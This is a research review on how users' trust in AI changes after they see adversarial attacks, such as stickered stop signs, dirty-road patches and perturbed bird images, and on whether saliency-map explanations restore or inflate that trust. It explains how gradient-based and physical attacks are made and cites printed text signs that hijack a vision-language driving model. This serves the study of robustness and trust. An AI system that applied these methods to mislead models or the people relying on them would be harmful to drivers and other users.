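# How seeing an adversarial attack affects users' trust in AI, and what explanation displays do to that trust

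## Attacks, explanation displays and how trust is measured

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input, or to an object in the world, that makes an AI system err where a person would not. The usual example is a stop sign with a few printed stickers on it, which a driver still recognises but a car's vision system fails to detect. Researchers study how far people's trust in a system falls after they see such a failure, and whether they keep acting on its output. They also study how people are then affected by explanation displays, which are anything shown beside an AI output to explain why the system gave it. A display might restore the lost trust, make trust more accurate, or raise it higher than the system deserves.

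### The stop sign that a car missed

Production cars do sometimes miss such a sign, though much less often than the fame of the example suggests. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent car models from best-selling US brands and drove them at 5 miles per hour across a rooftop car park towards signs with attack stickers. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. One car model recognised the clean stop sign every time but missed it in all three runs with each of two sticker designs. In the other 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, the attack had no effect in any run. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the papers introducing the attacks had reported against AI models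 the attacker had not seen.

Part of the gap may come from a previously overlooked design feature. Three of the four cars stored a sign after it had been visible for one second and kept it stored until they had driven past its position, even when the researchers removed the sign for a full minute. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed throughout the approach. But the car that missed the stop sign also had this feature, so the feature does not guarantee protection.

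Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, stuck black and white strips on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier gave the wrong label they had aimed for in 84.8% of the frames. Classification is an easier task than detection, because a classifier receives a picture cropped to the sign and only has to name it, while a detector must first find the sign in a whole street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that such altered signs did not fool the standard detectors of the time.

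In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) attacked YOLO v2, a detector that divides an image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, giving it 1,805 chances to detect a stop sign. Their attack lowers the highest stop-sign probability among these boxes until it falls below the detection threshold. With stickers on the sign, the detector missed it in 63.5% of the frames filmed outdoors. That rate is alarming for a detector on its own, but if a car stores what it detects, the remaining 36.5% of frames could easily be enough for the car to register the sign.

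### How an attacker makes an adversarial example

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies these attacks as evasion. The attacker modifies the input, not the trained model, keeping the input similar to the original but changing the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. The modified input is called an adversarial example.

The simplest recipe comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which calls it the fast gradient sign method:

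$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

- $x$ is the original image, written as a long list of numbers between 0 and 1 (three for each pixel, one per colour), and $x'$ is the altered image.
- $y$ is the correct label.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which training has already fixed.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training pushes the loss down. The attacker pushes it up.
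- $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image: for each number in the list, how fast the loss would rise if that number went up a little.
- $\mathrm{sign}$ keeps only the direction, +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is exactly zero).
- $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is the size of the change, and the attacker picks it.

The attacker works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's loss, then changes all the pixels at once in those directions by the same small amount, $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a value of 0.50 becomes 0.51 or 0.49. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes this limit as $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, meaning that no single value may change by more than $\epsilon$. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, say "speed limit", computes the loss for that label instead and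 changes the pixels to lower it.

The 2014 paper's hypothesis is that changes this small matter because neural networks behave too much like linear models. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction therefore shifts the total by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' sizes. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. With made-up weights of size 0.01 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the total moves by about 15. Random noise of the same strength would typically move it by about 0.04, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel. The attack's changes all shift the total the same way, but a person looking at the picture has no sense of that direction.

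Users can't rely on the model's confidence score to detect an attack either. In one test in the 2014 paper, a network got 89.4% of the adversarial examples wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. A user who checked the score before deciding whether to believe the output would have been reassured.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the one-step method was built for speed and does not try to find the smallest change that works. It describes a refinement that takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and trims the result so that the total change stays within epsilon. Projected gradient descent, which several of the trust experiments use, is a method of this kind. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) also uses it for defence. During training, the attack searches for the worst altered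 version of each image, and the network learns from that version.

All of these attacks need the gradient, which requires knowledge of the model's internals. NIST calls an attacker with that knowledge white-box. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system, and can only send it queries or build the attack on another model and hope it also works on the target. Wang and colleagues had to work as black-box attackers because carmakers do not publish their sign-recognition software. They used two openly available detectors to create their stickers.

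### Digital changes, physical changes and pictures nobody changed

In a digital attack, the attacker edits the image file itself, and the fast gradient method works unchanged. Attacking a physical road sign is harder, and Eykholt and colleagues (2017) list four reasons: a camera may not register a very faint change, the distance and angle keep shifting, the attacker cannot repaint the background, and printers do not reproduce every colour. They confine the change to a chosen area of the sign, penalise colours that print badly, and search for a single pattern that works on average over many photographs of the sign at different distances, angles and light levels. Their method discourages large changes but sets no fixed epsilon to keep them invisible. The resulting stickers are easy to see, but they look like graffiti, which most people ignore.

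This matters for trust because people can see some attacks more easily than others. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, note that most physical attacks on traffic signs use patches or projections that people can perceive. They built one that uses near-infrared light, which humans cannot see, so a passenger would have no visual clue that anybody had interfered with the sign. They report high success rates against 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes attacks that use readable text, such as "Turn left", which a vision-language model (a model that processes images and text together) takes as an instruction. These attacks succeeded in 81.8% of tests on a driving model called DriveLM. A bystander could read such a sign but might not recognise it as an attack.

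Natural adversarial images are unaltered photographs that people find easy to recognize but a classifier gets wrong. One might show a cat in an odd pose on a patterned sofa. The photograph happens to expose a weakness in the model, with no attacker and no perturbation for epsilon to limit. The security problem is also different, since catching attackers would not prevent these errors. To the user, however, a natural adversarial image looks the same as a digital attack, because in both cases the model gets an easy picture wrong.

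Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological literature, report that trust drops quickly when people see an algorithm make mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy. Adversarial examples are more or less designed to produce such mistakes, because the attacker starts with an input that people handle well and changes it only in ways that keep it easy for them. An attack demonstration is any occasion on which a user sees a system fail under attack, even if the user isn't told about the attack. Some experiments tell participants that someone tampered with the input, while others let them draw their own conclusions, and the two designs are not interchangeable.

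### How a saliency map comes about

The most common explanation display in this research is the saliency map, also called a heatmap or attribution map. It colours the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. There are many ways to compute one.

The plain gradient map uses nearly the same calculation as the attack. Pick a label $c$, for instance the one that the model predicted, and let $S_c$ be the score the model gives it. Then ask of every pixel how strongly that score would react to a small change there:

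$$M_{ij} = \max_{k} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's row and column, $k$ runs over its three colour values, and $M_{ij}$ is the brightness of the map at that point. The fraction is the same kind of derivative that the attacker computes. The attacker needs the direction of the effect, but the vertical bars remove it, so the map shows only the strength. These maps tend to look speckled because neighbouring pixels can have very different gradients.

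Grad-CAM (short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping) gives smoother pictures by working deeper in the network. An image classifier of the usual convolutional kind passes the image through layers of pattern detectors. The last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, each with high values wherever its own pattern occurs. In VGG16, a well-known network, there are 512 such grids of 14 by 14 cells. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight and adds the grids up:

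$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad M = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

$A^k$ is the $k$-th grid, $A^k_{ij}$ is its value in the cell at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. The weight $\alpha_k$ is therefore the average amount by which the score for label $c$ rises when the cells of grid $k$ become more active. The second step multiplies every grid by its weight, sums the results cell by cell and sets negative totals to zero, so that only evidence for the label remains. The program then stretches this small grid over the original photograph.

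A simple example with two grids shows the effect. Suppose the first grid has weight 0.5 and the second −0.2. A cell where they hold the values 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so it appears coloured on the map. A cell with values 0 and 6 gets −1.2, which becomes zero, so it appears blank. This blank cell may have strongly affected the decision as evidence against the label, but the viewer can't see that from the map.

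Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran a fairly clean experiment on what viewers can learn from such maps. Their maps came from a third technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer until every pixel has a share. The 64 participants looked at example images with the network's results, then predicted whether the network would recognise the cat or the horse in a new image. Those who saw maps beside the examples were right 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for those who did not and 50% for random guessing. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and even the participants who saw maps predicted the network's behaviour too poorly to be said to understand it very well.

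In one picture from that study, the network correctly identifies a train, and the map colours the rails underneath it. In another, the network identifies a train where there is none, and the map colours edges that resemble rails. Both maps are reasonable and arguably show what the network responded to, but neither shows whether the prediction is right, so viewers have to judge that from their own knowledge of trains.

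A saliency map shows which parts of an image mattered to the output, but not which features of those parts mattered, such as the shape of the rails, their texture or their contrast with the gravel. It also cannot easily show properties of the whole image, such as overall brightness. A plain gradient map is also local, meaning that it measures only the effect of tiny changes. If the score is already so high that tiny changes no longer move it, a decisive part of the image can appear dark. A map may therefore look plausible without being faithful, that is, without reflecting what actually drove the output.

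The main limitation here is that the calculation works for any label, so it will produce a map for the attacker's label on an attacked image. An attacker can also manipulate the map as well as the prediction. No map explains why the system went wrong, for example that someone put stickers on the sign. A user who has just watched a car miss a stop sign presumably wants that explanation, but most explanation displays show a map instead.

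### What researchers mean by trust

Psychologists mostly take their definition of trust from research on organisations, where it is "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". Some philosophers object that people cannot trust an AI system in this sense and can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair, because trust presupposes good will or a response to obligations, and machines have neither. Everett and colleagues grant that this may be correct but answer that it changes little for psychologists, since people do treat AI systems as things they can trust or distrust, and those attitudes have effects.

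Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely whether it deserves trust. Everett and colleagues separate actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness, and note that a system can have either without the other. An attack demonstration can immediately change how trustworthy a system seems, but not how trustworthy it is, because the system was equally vulnerable before. It is hard to say how users should react to a demonstration, because that depends on what they already knew. A user who had never heard of adversarial attacks has learnt something true about the system and should trust it less, at least where attacks are likely, while a user who already knew about them has learnt very little.

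Reported trust is how much people say they trust a system when researchers ask, usually on a rating scale. These scales can combine different kinds of judgment. A widely used one counts "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" toward the same total, although the first concerns performance and the second is closer to character. An attack might well lower the first rating but not the second, and the total would then understate how much the user's view of the system's competence had changed.

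Reliance is how often users act on the system's output. It often matches reported trust, but Everett and colleagues collect cases where the two diverge in both directions. Some people say they trust a system but do not use it, perhaps because the stakes frighten them. In one cross-cultural study, still a preprint, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but changed their judgements about equally after advice from either. A trust experiment that records only ratings could therefore miss an effect on reliance, or find an effect on reported trust that does not change what people do.

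### The reliance fraction and the switch fraction

Experimenters usually measure reliance by having the user answer each case alone, see the AI's output, and then give a final answer. This procedure yields two fractions, both of which Lu, Li and colleagues use in a bird-classification experiment in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*.

$$\text{reliance fraction} = \frac{\text{cases where the final answer matches the AI}}{\text{all cases}}$$

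$$\text{switch fraction} = \frac{\text{cases where the user first disagreed and the final answer matches the AI}}{\text{cases where the user first disagreed}}$$

Suppose a user works through 20 cases, agrees with the AI from the start on 12 of them and keeps those answers. On the other 8, the user disagrees at first and switches to the AI's answer 5 times. The reliance fraction is 17/20, or 85%, and the switch fraction is 5/8, or 62.5%. The first looks like strong reliance, but 12 of the 17 agreements would have occurred without the AI. The switch fraction excludes those 12 cases, so in that respect it is the better measure of influence. It is also noisier, because it is based on only 8 cases here, and for a user who disagrees only twice it can only be 0, 50 or 100%. If an experiment finds a shift in one fraction but not the other, this noise may be the only reason.

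Neither fraction distinguishes between users who switch to a correct AI output and users who switch to a wrong one. More reliance is better when the AI makes no mistakes during the measured phase of an experiment, but if some outputs are wrong, researchers also need a measure that separates reliance on correct outputs from reliance on wrong ones.

### Restored, calibrated and inflated trust

That figure concerns calibration. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes poor calibration as a gap, in either direction, between the operator's trust and the tool's actual trustworthiness. People who trust a tool too much accept its wrong recommendations, while those who trust it too little behave like the staff in a study of anaesthesia alarms, who took many of the alarms to be false and ignored them, at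 the risk of ignoring a real one.

Calibrated trust can mean two things. In the weaker sense, a user's trust matches the system's average accuracy. The automated assistant in the task that Lebiere and colleagues modelled pointed to the right place in 70% of trials, so an operator who believed it was right about 70% of the time would be calibrated in this sense, even without knowing which trials it got right. In the more demanding sense, trust is high on outputs that are right and low on outputs that are wrong. Only this second sense is much use against an attacker, because the attacker decides where the errors fall.

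An invented example shows the difference. An AI system gives 20 outputs, of which 16 are right and 4 are wrong because somebody has attacked them. A decision is appropriate if the user follows a right output or rejects a wrong one. Before seeing an attack, the user follows 14 right outputs and 3 wrong ones, and rejects 1 wrong one, which makes 14 + 1 = 15 appropriate decisions. After watching the system fail under attack, the user grows wary and follows only 8 right outputs and 1 wrong one. The user now rejects 3 wrong outputs, which makes 8 + 3 = 11 appropriate decisions. The designers then add an explanation display, and the table gives three invented results.

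| Situation (all figures invented) | Right outputs followed (of 16) | Wrong outputs followed (of 4) | Appropriate decisions (of 20) | Reliance fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demonstration | 14 | 3 | 15 | 85% |
| After the demonstration | 8 | 1 | 11 | 45% |
| With display A | 14 | 3 | 15 | 85% |
| With display B | 14 | 1 | 17 | 75% |
| With display C | 16 | 4 | 16 | 100% |

Display A restores trust to its original level, so the user again follows three out of four attacked outputs. Display B calibrates trust, because the user follows correct outputs as readily as before but remains more cautious about wrong ones. Display C inflates trust, because the user accepts every output from a system that is right 80% of the time.

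The reliance fraction ranks these displays in the wrong order, with C first and B last. Counting appropriate decisions gives a better order but still ranks C above A, because it treats every mistake as equally bad. That is unreasonable for a stop sign, where following a wrong output means driving through the junction and rejecting a right one means that the driver looks for themselves. Suppose the first mistake is five times as bad as the second. The total harm is then 2 + 3 × 5 = 17 units with display A, 7 with B and 20 with C. For the shaken user with no display it is 8 + 5 = 13, which is less than with A. Whenever following a wrong output is more than three times as bad as rejecting a right one, the user in this example is better off still shaken than with their trust restored by display A.

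A trust rating could easily miss this difference between the displays. Suppose users rate each of the 20 outputs from 1 to 7. A user with display A might give every output a 5, since they cannot tell the attacked cases from the rest. A user with display B might average 5.5 on the 16 right outputs and 3 on the 4 wrong ones, for an overall average of (16 × 5.5 + 4 × 3) / 20 = 5. An end-of-session questionnaire collects one rating of the whole system, and both users could honestly answer 5. The difference appears only when right and wrong outputs are counted separately, with 3 of the 4 wrong outputs followed with display A and 1 of 4 with display B.

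## Whether people recognise an attack when they see one

When an attack makes a self-driving car miss a stop sign, a person watching may conclude that somebody tampered with the sign or that the car malfunctioned. These conclusions give them different reasons to change their trust in the car. If the car only stops a little late, they may take that for normal driving.

An invented example shows how a driver's interpretation of an attack could change their trust in a car. Suppose the driver believes that the car misses 1% of stop signs, about as firmly as if they had watched it miss 1 sign in 100. The car then misses a sign with attack stickers on it. If the driver blames a malfunction, the record becomes 2 misses in 101 signs, and their estimate roughly doubles to 2%. If they think the car stopped properly, the record becomes 1 miss in 101, so they trust the car very slightly more. If they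 recognise the attack, their estimate for ordinary signs stays at 1% and they add a separate risk for tampered ones. If one sign in 10,000 is tampered with and the car misses all of those, the total risk rises only to about 1.01%.

A driver who correctly recognises an attack may have reason to lose less trust than one who wrongly blames a malfunction, but only if attacks are rare where they drive. Somebody who expects to be a target has more reason to worry about an attack than about a malfunction, because an attacker can repeat it and choose the worst place for it.

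Real people may not reason like this, but ordinary malfunctions do lower their trust. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) summarises a study by Mishler and Chen with 122 participants, in which trust in an automated car fell significantly after both a malfunction and a request to take over. In the simulator study *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays*, drivers' trust fell after both failures they experienced, especially the explicit one.

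### Two videos of a car under attack

For *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (2023), Zhang, Chen and Xiong recruited 100 US car owners online and asked them what they thought they had seen. Only 8 of them reported any experience with autonomous driving.

Participants first rated four images on a scale from 1 to 7: a clean stop sign, the same sign altered by an attack, a clean road, and the same road with a dirty patch designed to mislead a lane-keeping system. They rated how well they and a current AI system could read the sign or the lane lines, and how safely each would drive there. The researchers did not tell them that any image showed an attack. Participants saw that the altered images were harder, and they rated the AI below human drivers overall. But in reading the altered images, they rated the AI below themselves only on the stop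 sign, not on the dirty road. Their average ratings of the AI were above the midpoint of 4 for both.

Each participant then imagined supervising an automated car and watched one of two simulated 11-second videos, assigned at random. In the stop-sign video (57 participants), the car fails to recognise the altered sign and overshoots it near the junction, without hitting anything. In the dirty-road video (43 participants), the car drives normally for 5 seconds, then swerves left at the patch and hits an oncoming truck.

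Of the 57 people who watched the stop-sign video, 54 said that the car or the AI had stopped at the sign, and 13 said that the AI had not stopped or that a human had intervened. These counts overlap because the researchers could file one answer under several themes. Someone who wrote that the AI ignored the sign and the human stopped the car could be in both. That leaves between 41 and 44 people who described a car stopping and mentioned no failure. Only three described the sign as tampered with, one of them as "possibly vandalized".

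The failure was hard for the dirty-road viewers to miss because it ended in a crash. Of these 43 people, 28 described an AI malfunction, error or confusion, and 24 mentioned the condition of the road. Several took the patch for ice, including one who thought it "could have been a patch of black ice" that made the car swerve.

Participants also rated whether an accident or an intentional attack had caused the situation. Neither group believed it was an attack, although the stop-sign viewers rated that explanation slightly higher (p = .033). The dirty-road viewers agreed more strongly that it was an accident, but "accident" can also mean a crash, so some of them may have been reporting the collision. The written answers are better evidence, and in them most stop-sign viewers saw nothing wrong, while most dirty-road viewers saw a malfunction.

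Zhang and colleagues suggest that many human drivers overshoot stop signs, so viewers may not have noticed a violation. They also concede that the sign's size, angle and distance in the video may have hidden the alteration. A driver in a real car might notice the attack more easily, or might miss it while distracted by a phone.

### How trust changed after each video

Participants rated six statements at the start of the survey and again at the end. One was "I can trust AI in autonomous driving." Across both ratings, participants who saw the stop sign agreed with it more than those who saw the dirty road (p = .015), and the gap was wider at the end (p < .001).

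Trust among the stop-sign viewers probably rose a little after they watched a video of a car missing a stop sign under attack. This is a rough inference from the test results, because the text of the paper gives no averages for this item. If the dirty-road viewers had lost trust and the stop-sign viewers had not changed, the overall fall would have been about as statistically clear as the widening of the gap between the groups, but the paper reports no overall fall. The answers on wariness showed a similar pattern, except that the stop-sign viewers did not change. Participants became more wary of AI in autonomous driving overall, mainly because of those who had seen the crash.

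The paper also states that participants "reduced their trust" after the study (p = .035), but this probably refers to the sixth statement rather than to trust in general. In that statement, participants rated whether they would trust AI in driving more if they better understood how it reads its surroundings. The paper goes through the six statements in order and reports this result last, in wording similar to the sixth statement's. However, Zhang and colleagues' conference slides attach the same figure to lowered trust among the dirty-road viewers. If the order is the right guide, participants came to doubt that knowing more about the AI would make them trust it more. This result is small but relevant to whether explanation displays can repair trust.

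These results don't isolate the effect of an attack, because everybody had rated both pairs of images before giving their second set of answers, and no group watched a drive without an attack. The two videos also differ in both outcome and type of attack. In a separate experiment, *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that a failure by an automated aid lowered trust more when the person's final result was also bad. The crash alone might therefore explain why the dirty-road viewers lost trust. One way to separate the effect of the crash from that of the attack would be to show the same swerve once with the truck and once with an empty lane.

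### What viewers wanted the car to tell them

The survey also asked what information the car should have provided. The researchers sorted the written answers into themes, and again, one answer could fall under more than one theme.

| What viewers asked for | Dirty-road video (43 people) | Stop-sign video (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| An alert | 34 (79.1%) | 19 (33.3%) |
| An explanation of the AI's decision | 20 (46.5%) | 11 (19.3%) |
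| An explanation of the AI's error | 18 (41.9%) | 8 (14%) |

A further 11 dirty-road viewers wanted the car to ask the driver to take over, and 20 stop-sign viewers wanted it to point out the stop sign. Dirty-road viewers were asked what would help drivers take over safely, while stop-sign viewers were asked what would help drivers "avoid the STOP sign violation". Although this wording revealed that there had been a violation, 25 stop-sign viewers still gave answers suggesting that they did not see why a driver would need to take over.

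Many of these requests assume that the car can detect that something is wrong. One viewer wanted the AI to tell the driver that it was having difficulty recognising a stop sign. But a car that has missed the sign may not detect any difficulty, and an attacked classifier can give a very high confidence score. Another viewer asked for a screen showing what the AI was detecting, with a message such as "stop sign approaching". An attacked car could meet that request without detecting the attack, because the message would not appear. The driver would then have to notice that the message was missing, which is hard for someone who has handed over the driving.

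### Why people expect AI to read an altered sign

Zhang and colleagues' participants had at least some doubts about the altered stop sign. An earlier survey by Garcia, Mishler and colleagues, *Drivers' Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems* (2022), measured such doubts more closely. They recruited 281 people through a university's research participation system and analysed the answers of the 205 who passed two attention checks. (A 2021 conference abstract presented part of the same data, so the two count as one study.) Participants saw an ordinary stop sign and one covered with a multicoloured pattern, generated with the method of Eykholt and colleagues, without being told that the pattern was malicious. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the image showed a stop sign and that current AI technology would classify it as one.

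People rated themselves 4.96 on the original sign and 4.92 on the altered one, and rated the AI 4.50 and 4.15. They therefore suspected that the pattern would affect an AI more than it affected them, but still thought the AI would probably handle the altered sign. People who had more trust in AI for driving also tended to rate it higher on the altered sign, though the correlation was weak (0.27). People who said they understood AI better were not significantly more sceptical about how it would do on that sign.

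Garcia and colleagues call the rating of 4.15 out of 5 a large overestimate, because the attack had reduced the accuracy of the classifier in the original research to 0%. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the rating measures agreement with a statement, not a predicted success rate. The statement was also about "current AI technology", which most people would presumably take to include the cars on sale. Wang and colleagues found that attacks could work every time against certain functions of commercial cars, but succeeded much less often overall than expected. Participants who expected a car to read the altered sign might well have been right about many real cars, even if they could not have said why.

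The ratings in *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs* (2025) show how people arrive at their expectations of AI. Garcia, Chen and colleagues took two images each of 11 road signs and made three altered versions of every image. The first version had a change that people can barely see, made using projected gradient descent. The second had a visible attack pattern, and the third had its pixels scrambled so that neither people nor AI should be able to read it. The researchers analysed ratings from 166 licensed US drivers, on a scale from 1 to 7.

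Averaged over the ratings for humans and for AI, the original signs and the nearly invisible attack both scored 6.16, the visible attack 6.15 and the scrambled images 2.54. The researchers had expected people to overestimate the AI more when they could not see the attack, but visibility made no difference. Participants seem to have judged whether they could read the sign themselves and assumed that the AI would do about as well. That assumption works for scrambled images but not for adversarial examples, which attackers design to remain readable to people.

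People rated images with the visible pattern slightly lower in the 2022 survey, but not in this one. Perhaps they think about the pattern only when they compare two versions of one sign, and stop when they have to rate 88 images twice. This survey took 55 minutes on average, and the researchers mention fatigue.

### Noticing something odd on the road

Security researchers who build physical attacks sometimes test whether drivers would notice them. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), the source of the dirty-road video, showed people images from the approach to the patch and asked whether they would take over driving. Even with the most conspicuous version, fewer than 25% said they would have taken over before the patch began to take effect.

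*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes an attack that lets sunlight through slots in a panel, casting bright stripes that lane detectors mistake for road markings. Participants watched simulated drives and failed to identify the attack in 80% of trials on a clear day and 85% on a wet road. In clear-day videos without an attack, they flagged nothing in 86% of trials. On clear days, they therefore raised an alarm in about 20% of trials with the attack and 14% without it, so most of the alarms during attacks may have had nothing to do with the stripes.

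Attack objects can look less suspicious than some harmless ones. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), participants judged a traffic cone shaped to evade detection by a car's sensors to be no more suspicious than a normal cone, and less suspicious than some ordinary broken cones.

Some adversarial patches, however, are evidently strange enough to alarm people, at least when a researcher shows them one. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), 30 people sat in the driver's seat of a parked car and looked at images of attacks. When they saw a printed adversarial patch from earlier research, 80% said they would take over.

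A driver who takes over because a patch looks odd may not have recognised an attack, and some drivers may notice the change without acting on it. In a simulator study of 20 drivers by Aliebrahimi (2022), *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, 15 later picked "physical change of stop sign" from a list of unusual events, but only 7 of those 15 had stopped the car.

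### What an unrecognised attack does to trust

Attacks may limit themselves when users can see the errors they cause. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against people who make decisions with AI, argues that even small drops in accuracy quickly erode trust, so users who see a few conspicuous errors stop relying on the system and the attacker loses influence over their decisions. This argument does not apply to the stop-sign video, where most viewers thought the car was working properly. An attacker whose errors pass for normal behaviour could repeat the attack without reducing trust, and each apparent success might even increase it.

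If users see the failure but not the attack, they can lose trust as they would after any malfunction, and they may draw the wrong lesson. A driver who blames black ice will be careful in winter but not around a dirty patch on a dry summer road. A driver who blames the AI in general may stop using it on roads where it works well. Neither learns to be careful in the places where an attacker would strike, so their trust is no better calibrated against attacks than before.

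People who do not recognise an attack cannot learn from it that such attacks exist, and they have no reason to blame the attacker instead of the car. If trust holds steady after an attack in an experiment, participants may have forgiven the system or may never have noticed that it failed, and researchers can only find out which by asking them what they saw.

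## How much trust falls when an assisting model is attacked

In theory, an attack should reduce users' trust in a system more than an ordinary error does. People lose trust in a system when they see it fail. Often nobody tells them the right answer, so they notice failures only where they know the answer themselves, and they judge the system by those cases. Adversarial examples stay easy for people, so users can notice the failures they cause.

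### Why errors on easy cases should matter more

There is good evidence that people lose trust in a system after seeing it fail, but not every study finds this. Lu and colleagues cite *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, subtitled "people erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". Avoiding an algorithm is a mistake if, even with its errors, it outperforms what people use instead. But *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) cites an older experiment on automated engine monitoring, in which participants kept relying on the system even after a simulated catastrophic failure.

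Errors on easy tasks were known for being especially damaging to trust long before anyone ran trust experiments with adversarial examples. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that automation failures on tasks operators can easily do themselves undermine trust in automated aids. Lu and Yin (2021) found that when people get little feedback on a model's performance, their trust and reliance often drop significantly if they disagree with the model on a task they feel sure about.

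This isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose a user thinks a bird classifier has an 80% chance of being good (right 90% of the time) and a 20% chance of being poor (right half the time). The user picks one of nine species and then sees that the classifier disagrees.

- If the user is certain of the species, the classifier must be wrong. A poor classifier is wrong five times as often as a good one, so the chance that this one is good drops from 80% to 44%.
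- If the user has only a one-in-three chance of being right, disagreement is likely either way: 69% with a good classifier and 79% with a poor one. The chance that it is good drops only to 78%.

(These figures assume that the user and the classifier err independently, and that wrong answers spread evenly over the other eight species.)

The argument is weakest in its claim about where attacks cause errors. An attack leaves a picture about as hard for people as it was before. A stop sign stays easy, but a sparrow that most people can't name stays hard, and they may not notice a wrong label on it. So an attacker who wants to damage trust will waste some attacks by picking pictures at random. Whether attacks do more damage than ordinary errors depends on which pictures the model already gets wrong. If it mostly fails on pictures that people also find hard, even random attacks will add errors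 on easy ones. But if it already fails on easy pictures, as it does with natural adversarial images, an attack shows users nothing new.

### Attacks on birds that people can name

Lu and colleagues ran an experiment to find out whether attacks on easy pictures do more damage than attacks on random ones. They trained an image classifier to recognise nine kinds of bird, such as sparrows and gulls, and it got 96% of its test pictures right. To learn which pictures people find easy, they had 179 people name 20 birds each without any help. They then gave each picture a score:

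$$s_i = \frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{J_i}$$

Here $J_i$ is the number of people who saw picture $i$, and $n_i(y)$ is how many of them called it species $y$. If 14 out of 20 people say "gull" and no other species gets more votes, the score is 0.7. Lu and colleagues treated pictures with above-median scores as ones that people feel confident about. The score measures agreement, which is a reasonable stand-in for confidence, although people can make the same guess without being sure of it. They also trained a second network to predict from a picture whether people would be confident about it, and it was right 87% of the time.

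The main experiment used US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 225 of them passed the attention checks. Each participant identified 26 birds, answering once before seeing the classifier's answer and once after.

Half of the first 16 pictures were easy and half were hard, and the researchers attacked 5 of them with projected gradient descent. Some participants saw attacks on 5 random pictures, and others on the 5 pictures that the second network rated as most likely to be easy. The attacks made the classifier answer with either a random wrong species or the species that the picture resembled least, as measured inside the network, which made four groups of participants. After a survey, everyone named 10 more birds of medium difficulty. The researchers attacked none of these pictures, and the classifier got all of them right. Participants rated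 their trust at the end.

Participants who saw attacks on easy pictures had a significantly lower reliance fraction over the last 10 birds than those who saw random attacks (p = 0.031, η² = 0.021). Their reported trust was also lower, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07, η² = 0.015), and the switch fraction did not differ significantly. In the survey halfway through, they also tended to rate the classifier as less competent, less reliable and less understandable. The size of the error in the attacked answer had no clear effect on any measure.

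The effect is small (η² = 0.021). The placement of the attacks accounts for about 2% of the variation in reliance between participants. If the groups are equal in size, their means differ by about 0.29 standard deviations. If we picked one participant at random from each group, the one who had seen random attacks would rely on the classifier more about 58% of the time.

The gap in trust is about 0.25 standard deviations, nearly the same. So one p-value being below 0.05 and the other above it doesn't show that the placement of attacks affects what people do but not how they feel. The null result for the switch fraction isn't strong evidence either, because that measure is very noisy with only 10 birds per participant.

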